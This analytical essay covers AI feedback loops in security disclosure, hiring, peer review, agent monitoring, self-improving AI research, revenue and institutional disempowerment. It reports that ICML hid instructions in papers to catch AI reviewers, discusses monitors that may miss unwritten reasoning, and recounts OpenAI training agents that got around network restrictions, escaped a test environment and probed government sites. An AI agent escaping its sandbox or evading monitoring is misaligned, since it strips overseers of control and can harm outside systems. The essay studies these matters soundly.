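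Slower reporting would help that volunteer, and Anthropic agrees on a pace with maintainers before it sends a project many findings. But delay is becoming riskier. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, so from January 2027 the company will generally publish serious ones after 30 days instead of 90. In the ledger, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to about 1,670 between September and November, which fits this explanation.

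A maintainer who fixes serious flaws one at a time, taking two weeks for each, can patch about six in 90 days but only two in 30. AI that helps write patches is close to a necessity for that person. The danger from known flaws has been modest so far, since VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 it traced.

### Job applications, peer reviews and receipts

By the middle of 2025, people were sending about 11,000 job applications a minute through LinkedIn, 45% more than a year earlier. AI makes applications easier to write but harder to tell apart. A tailored letter used to show that an applicant had made an effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied a freelancing website and found that employers valued such letters much less once AI could write them. They estimate that if employers could learn nothing from the letters, workers in the top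 fifth by ability would get 19% fewer jobs and those in the bottom fifth 14% more.

Employers can use AI to sort the applications, but this may bring in more AI-written ones. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu et al., 2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants whose CVs were written by the same model that did the screening were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Applicants who suspect this have a good reason to write their CVs with AI, preferably with the model the employer uses.

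AI does better when it gathers new evidence. In a 2025 experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel compared interviews by AI with interviews by people. People made the hiring decisions in both cases. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more of the applicants were still in the job a month after starting. Employers could also give applicants a short test of the work itself, meet them in person, or limit how often they apply, as Google does by allowing three applications every 30 days.

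Peer review has a similar problem. ICLR, a large AI conference, received about 19,500 papers and 75,800 reviews for its 2026 meeting. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, judged that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews but only 1% of the papers.

A much larger share of an AI detector's accusations are false when few texts are written by AI. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones. If AI wrote a fifth of 20,000 texts, the detector flags 3,800 correctly and 80 wrongly, so about 2% of its accusations are false. If AI wrote only 1% of them, it flags 190 correctly and 99 wrongly, so about a third are false.

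Detectors vary widely in accuracy. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. In 2025 Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector made almost no errors of either kind on longer passages, while an open-source one wrongly flagged a large share of human writing. Even with a perfect detector, an editor would still need another way to judge whether a review is any good.

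Rules alone have had mixed results. In late 2023 the American Association for Cancer Research banned reviewers from using AI. The amount of AI-written text in its reviews fell by half, then more than doubled within months. ICML, an AI conference, enforced its rule in 2026 without a detector. It hid instructions in the papers telling any AI that read them to include two particular phrases in its review. An honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance, and the conference rejected nearly 500 papers whose authors had broken their promise to review without AI. This method will work less well now that reviewers know to look for hidden text.

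Other organizations have tried to reduce the number of submissions. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each researcher to six grant applications a year, after finding that one person had sent more than 40 in a single round. The computer-science section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, stopped accepting surveys and opinion pieces that hadn't already passed peer review. IJCAI, another AI conference, introduced a $100 fee for papers whose authors had more than one submission. A cap like the NIH's costs very little to run and hardly affects most researchers, so it seems sensible to try one before buying a detector.

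Fake images can be easier to deal with, because there is often another record of what happened. AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, said AI-made receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it saw in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. Software can look for traces the image generator left in the file, but a cheat can remove these by photographing the screen. An employer who issues company cards can compare a claim with the bank's record of the payment. That record won't show what the employee bought, but it will expose a claim for a purchase that never happened.

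### AI that monitors AI

AI agents also act on computer systems, and a company that runs thousands of them can't have people read everything they do. It can use another model as a monitor, which reads their output and written reasoning and refers suspicious cases to a person. If agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, people still have to review a thousand false alarms a day.

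More capable AI agents may need better monitors. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for an Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. The team worries that reading what models write will catch less as they improve, because they do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team is therefore developing tools that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

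AI is harder to replace here than in any of the other cases, because nobody could hire enough people to watch so many agents. But companies decide how many agents to run and what to let them do. They can deny an agent access to systems it doesn't need, require a person's approval for anything irreversible, or delay a model's release. Each of these makes agents less useful, which is presumably why companies prefer to add monitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a public measure of how well AI companies oversee their agents' actions, which would help outsiders judge whether monitoring is keeping up.

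### When the loop grows and when it settles

In some of these cases the remedy leads to a stronger challenge, much as spraying leaves a farmer with resistant insects. Suppose a 1% increase in attacks leads defenders to increase defence by *a*%, and a 1% increase in defence leads attackers to increase attacks by *b*%. After one round, the original 1% increase in attacks has led to a further increase of *ab*%. As with the branching ratio, the increases die out if *ab* is below 1 and keep growing if it is above 1.

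Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for any of these cases, but we can make rough guesses about them. In code review, nobody is trying to get bad code past the reviewer. Faster review may encourage engineers to write more, but only as much as the company is willing to pay for. Cheats, however, can revise their work until it passes a detector, so each improvement in detection gives them a new test to pass.

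Determined attackers depend on a supply of security flaws, which defenders can reduce. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a month to a large body of software, and maintainers fix 5% of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at 100/0.05 = 2,000. If AI triples the amount of new code and the flaws in it, the number rises towards 6,000. If AI also helps maintainers fix 20% a month, the number settles at 300/0.2 = 1,500, lower than before. People would still use AI both to write code and to fix it, but the pace wouldn't have to keep increasing. The slow patching since April suggests that volunteer projects are still far from fixing 20% a month.

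Much also depends on whether senders lose anything by wasting a reader's time. A spammer can send a false bug report for almost nothing, while the maintainer loses an hour reading it. Suppose a report costs 50 cents to generate and has a 1% chance of earning a $500 reward, so the sender makes an average profit of $4.50. If the sender must also leave a $10 deposit, and loses it when the report is false, that profit becomes an average loss of about $5.40. A careful researcher who is right 60% of the time loses an average of $4 per report in deposits but still expects $300 in rewards. The deposit deters the spammer without any AI, and it would work just as well if AI made false reports more convincing, as long as maintainers could still identify them.

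The software company needed no deposit, because it paid for both the writing and the reviewing and could cut back on either. Nobody can charge attackers a deposit or limit them to six attempts a year, so defenders have to rely on removing flaws faster than programmers add them.

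## Whether the growth of AI capability can drive itself

At least three loops could keep AI growing. In the *research loop*, AI can help to invent better AI. In the *revenue loop*, AI companies can spend their revenue on more computing, which lets them train and sell more AI. In the *demand loop*, using AI can create needs that more AI meets, such as reviewing AI-written code and fixing security flaws. AI that reviews this code gives companies a reason to buy more AI, but it doesn't make the next model better. People take part in the research loop as researchers, in the revenue loop as customers and investors, and in the demand loop as the final buyers, so they could drop out of one loop and remain essential to another.

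### The condition for research that speeds itself up

Economists who model research usually assume that twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work, and that each advance makes the next one harder to find. If *A* is the capability of AI and *R* is the research effort, a simple formula for this is

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

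where λ measures the returns to effort and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With λ at 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. With β at 0.5, doubling capability makes further progress about 29% slower for the same effort.

*R* depends on hiring while people do the research, but rises with *A* if AI does all of it. If an AI twice as capable does twice as much research, *A* can replace *R*, and the growth rate becomes *A*^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

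The table below sets λ at 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling of capability takes a year.

| β | λ/β | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 31 months | 16.7 years |

With β at 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If this continued forever, capability would become infinite after about 15 years, so the formula must stop applying before then. With β at 0.75, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last. The second doubling would take about 11 months in the first case and 13 months in the second, so it would be hard to tell the cases apart from that doubling alone.

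AI does the research in all three rows, so capability keeps growing without human researchers even when λ is below β. The condition determines only whether growth accelerates, whereas the branching ratio determines whether a chain of inventions continues at all.

The condition is also harder to meet if people still do part of the work. Suppose that doubling *A* raises *R* only 1.5 times, because human researchers can't keep up with AI's output. The growth rate is then *A*^(0.585λ−β), so progress speeds up only if λ is more than about 1.7 times β, and a ratio of 1.2 would no longer be enough.

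### Estimates on both sides of the line

λ/β is easier to estimate than λ or β alone. If capability has grown at a steady rate while research effort was also growing, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. In that case λ/β is the number of times capability doubled for each doubling of effort. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI applied this kind of reasoning to older software and found a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision.

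Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organization Forethought, used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI in 2025. Their plausible range, from 0.4 to 3.6, includes both rapid acceleration and a marked slowdown. They also assumed that software must eventually reach some limit. On that basis, they gave a 60% chance that automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, but only a 20% chance of more than ten.

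Much of the uncertainty is about what counts as research effort. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that AI algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year, or about 2.6 doublings. If research effort quadrupled each year, λ/β would be 1.3. If it grew eightfold, the ratio would be below 0.9. AI companies' computing has grown much faster than their research staff, so the ratio will support acceleration if effort is measured mostly by staff, but not if it is measured mostly by computing. Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 Epoch AI newsletter that the debate needs experiments, which seems right given how little these historical records can settle.

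### Computing as a bottleneck

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If AI supplied a million new researchers but no new computers, most of them would have to wait to run their experiments. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and computing at four leading AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can substitute for computing. In their basic model, the two were good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. A second version assumed that experiments had to grow along with the largest models. Its elasticity was about zero, meaning that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra computers. The data were nearly the same, so the result depends mainly on whether researchers can learn what they need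 from small experiments.

Growth in AI capability may be able to drive itself, because a more efficient algorithm lets the same computers run more experiments, and a better researcher wastes fewer of them. But a shortage of computing power could limit this, since some methods work only in very large models, and nobody can discover those with little computing power.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than public estimates had typically suggested. Kaplan nevertheless called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a company can use most of its computers to find a better method and relatively few to train the model that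 uses it. But algorithmic progress then depends on computing too, and the research loop can't run for long without funding.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's tasks, mostly about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

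The trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human task times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't add the same difficulty each time, either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress look too impressive, but the recent rise from 1 hour to 27 hours is mostly outside the range where the problem occurs.

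A steady doubling time doesn't show that AI is driving its own growth, because companies have also been hiring people and buying computers. A shortening doubling time would be better evidence. METR's original estimate, in March 2025, was longer, at about seven months, so progress seems to have sped up. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* traces the acceleration in several measures to 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI could do very little AI research in 2024, so that acceleration came mostly from human ideas.

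Test performance can also be a poor guide to work inside a company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio wouldn't affect the growth rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which is a more serious problem for forecasts of an early end to human research.

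### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on the research loop so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

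According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the main measurement, an index that combines many tests, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR may have stronger evidence than these figures, but readers can't check because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative.

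*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. With λ at 0.6, this would take about 2.5 times the research effort, which is plausible for a company whose engineers use AI all day.

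Forecasters disagree about how far this will go. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation could put full "recursive self-improvement" (AI improving itself without people) less than a year away. Davidson (2026), one of the two Forethought researchers, is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He divides the research loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the first link now looks much stronger than he had believed. A twofold speed-up without faster growth in computing also counts against the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. But he says computing could still become a bottleneck later, and he thinks the acceleration may or may not be sustained.

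Davidson's caution seems justified, because the formula allows a large speed-up even when λ is below β. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.75, and AI quickly raises research effort fourfold. Progress becomes 2.3 times as fast. If AI then does all the research, and effort rises only in proportion to capability, the pace falls by about 10% with each further doubling of capability. While AI was taking over the human work, the speed-up would look exactly like the start of an explosion. Davidson adds that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without later acceleration.

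People still do essential parts of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do. But the company says its staff still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

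The agents' abilities are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs the models.

Of the five jobs in invention, AI is doing more of the finding and testing, while people still do most of the choosing. METR tried to measure some of the judgment that choosing requires by asking models to design new tests of AI. Its researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A research loop that needs people to choose its direction can still go very fast, but their judgment will eventually limit its speed.

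### Revenue that pays for computing

Suppose an AI company spends 80 cents of every dollar it earns on computing, and each dollar of computing brings in $1.50 a year later. Every dollar of revenue then leads to $1.20 the next year, and the company grows by 20% a year without outside money. If a dollar of computing brings in only $1.10, every dollar of revenue leads to 88 cents the next year, and the company shrinks unless investors make up the difference. Better research can raise the return on computing, but the return depends on how much customers will pay.

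Anthropic's customers have been spending very quickly. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. But growth over the previous quarter slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit in the second quarter, and it mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing. (The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.)

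The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, revenue would take about 13 years to cover them. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, the next two years' revenue would cover them. Anthropic has therefore made these commitments on the assumption that the revenue loop will keep running fast, though it presumably has many years to pay.

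Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. Todd gives a simpler explanation for this acceleration than a loop that speeds itself up. OpenAI had been growing by three to four times a year and Anthropic by about ten times, so the average growth rate rose as Anthropic became a bigger part of the total, without either company having to accelerate. Anthropic's growth of 47% a quarter is about 4.7 times a year, so this source of acceleration may already be fading.

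Turning revenue into computing capacity also takes time. In September, heavy use of GPT-6 Astra left OpenAI so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month service, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). More revenue will eventually pay for more chips and power stations, but these take much longer to build than customers take to sign up.

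Investors are also part of this loop. Anthropic offered about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November, the largest offering on record according to the Associated Press. That is only about 9% of its commitments. Investors can keep the loop going at a loss only as long as they expect somebody to buy the product.

### Whether firms and AI agents could do without human buyers

Many of AI's customers are companies, some of which use it to make or sell more AI. In September 2025, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which needs enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips. This raises the question of whether such an arrangement could continue indefinitely without ordinary people buying anything.

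The growth of AI capability could drive itself, at least as a matter of accounting. Suppose an economy makes goods worth 100 a year, of which people buy 80 and firms buy 20 to expand. If AI replaced most workers and people could afford only 20, firms could still sell everything by buying 80 worth of chips, power stations, mines and AI services from one another. The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky made essentially this argument early in the twentieth century, and imagined an economy in which machines had replaced all but one worker. Production could go on as long as firms kept buying machines to make more machines.

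The accounting doesn't explain why anyone would want to do this. A firm builds a chip factory because it expects to sell chips, and the buyers must expect to sell something too. If the firms' owners never intend to consume more, they need another reason to expand. They might want power or status, or fear being overtaken by rivals, as in Dafoe's theory of competition. These are human motives, but a few owners could have them while everyone else's wants no longer affected what companies make.

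AI agents can already place orders, but they can't own anything under today's legal systems, so they spend money on behalf of people or organizations. An agent with a budget and a broad instruction to expand a business could create a lot of demand that nobody specifically chose. Its owner could stop it, but only if they were paying attention and had something to gain by stopping it. This is currently the weakest of the three loops, because companies still make most of their money, directly or through other companies, from things that people want. It could become much stronger if people's share of income fell.

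### Institutions that need people less

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues take up that possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed them. Companies needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures needed people to pass them on. If AI can fill all these roles, a government can neglect its citizens without becoming poor or weak. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling, as long as each company or ministry replaces people when AI is cheaper or better.

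Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses in one area would make losses in others harder to prevent. People with less income have less money to spend on political campaigns, and a state that depends on AI companies for its revenue has less reason to regulate them. This version of the strong claim about technology is about whether people keep enough bargaining power to steer it, so it doesn't require technology to have a will of its own.

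Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that he doubted this would happen if each AI system reliably did what its owner intended, at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AI systems to warn them if they were losing influence and to help them prevent it. That would help a great deal, but only people who still had power could act on the warning. Competition could also lead every owner to give AI more authority even if they all disliked the result, much as Veblen's firms all bought typewriters.

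Institutions can also serve people they do not need. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Oil states are the closest test we have, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens. Many have been undemocratic, but Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them. But Norway still needs its people to run hospitals, staff its army and do nearly everything else, so it has never faced a test as severe as the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

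### Mechanize's essay and OpenAI's pause

Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI agents, argued in a 2025 essay that AI's future "is already written". Its founders include Erdil and Besiroglu, who had worked on the estimates of λ/β at Epoch AI. The company argues that new technologies tend to appear soon after they become possible, which is why people so often invent the same thing independently. Societies that had no contact also developed farming, cities and writing. People have sometimes held back a technology, but in Mechanize's view rarely for long when the technology offers large benefits that nothing else can provide. Mechanize concludes that AI will eventually automate the whole economy, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for somebody else to do it.

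Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence than the essay needs, because estimates of how often it happens vary enormously. Societies on both sides of the Atlantic developed cities, but people in ancient Mexico put wheels on small figures and apparently never built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. Societies that develop broadly similar technology can also differ greatly in when they develop it and who controls it. A world that automated work over a century, with widely shared ownership, would be very different from one that did so in five years for the benefit of a few companies, even if both ended with the same machines.

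Katja Grace, an AI researcher, had answered a similar argument in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She lists technologies that people have restrained, including human cloning, some kinds of medical research and geoengineering. Mechanize could fairly reply that none of these offers as much money or military power as AI. That makes restraint difficult but not impossible. Mechanize also sells a product that helps bring about the future it calls inevitable, which is a reason to examine its argument carefully, though not to dismiss it.

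OpenAI's pause in the autumn of 2026 is a small test of whether people can still stop AI training. On 20 September, an AI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. An automated monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had already paused some training in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment.

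The September pause is good evidence against the most literal reading of Mechanize's title. Despite fierce competition, OpenAI stopped its most important research because its staff thought it was unsafe, although no customer or court forced it to. OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that a central system can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At least for now, people at OpenAI have both the authority and the technical means to interrupt the research loop.

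The pause was a fairly small setback for OpenAI, however. It lasted 11 days, about a tenth of the time METR's horizons take to double. ChatGPT and the company's services for developers kept running throughout, so the revenue loop continued while part of the research loop stopped. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI planned from the start to resume when it had better safeguards, and that it expects to pause again as other problems emerge. An 11-day delay is compatible with Mechanize's claim that nobody can hold back the technology for good.

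A longer pause would depend much more on rivals. If a competitor's models improved tenfold a year by some measure while OpenAI's stood still, their score would rise by about 7% in 11 days but more than triple in six months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival companies earlier in September, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be difficult. Governments could make a joint pause easier to enforce. That month, President Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers with China, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead and intended to stay there.
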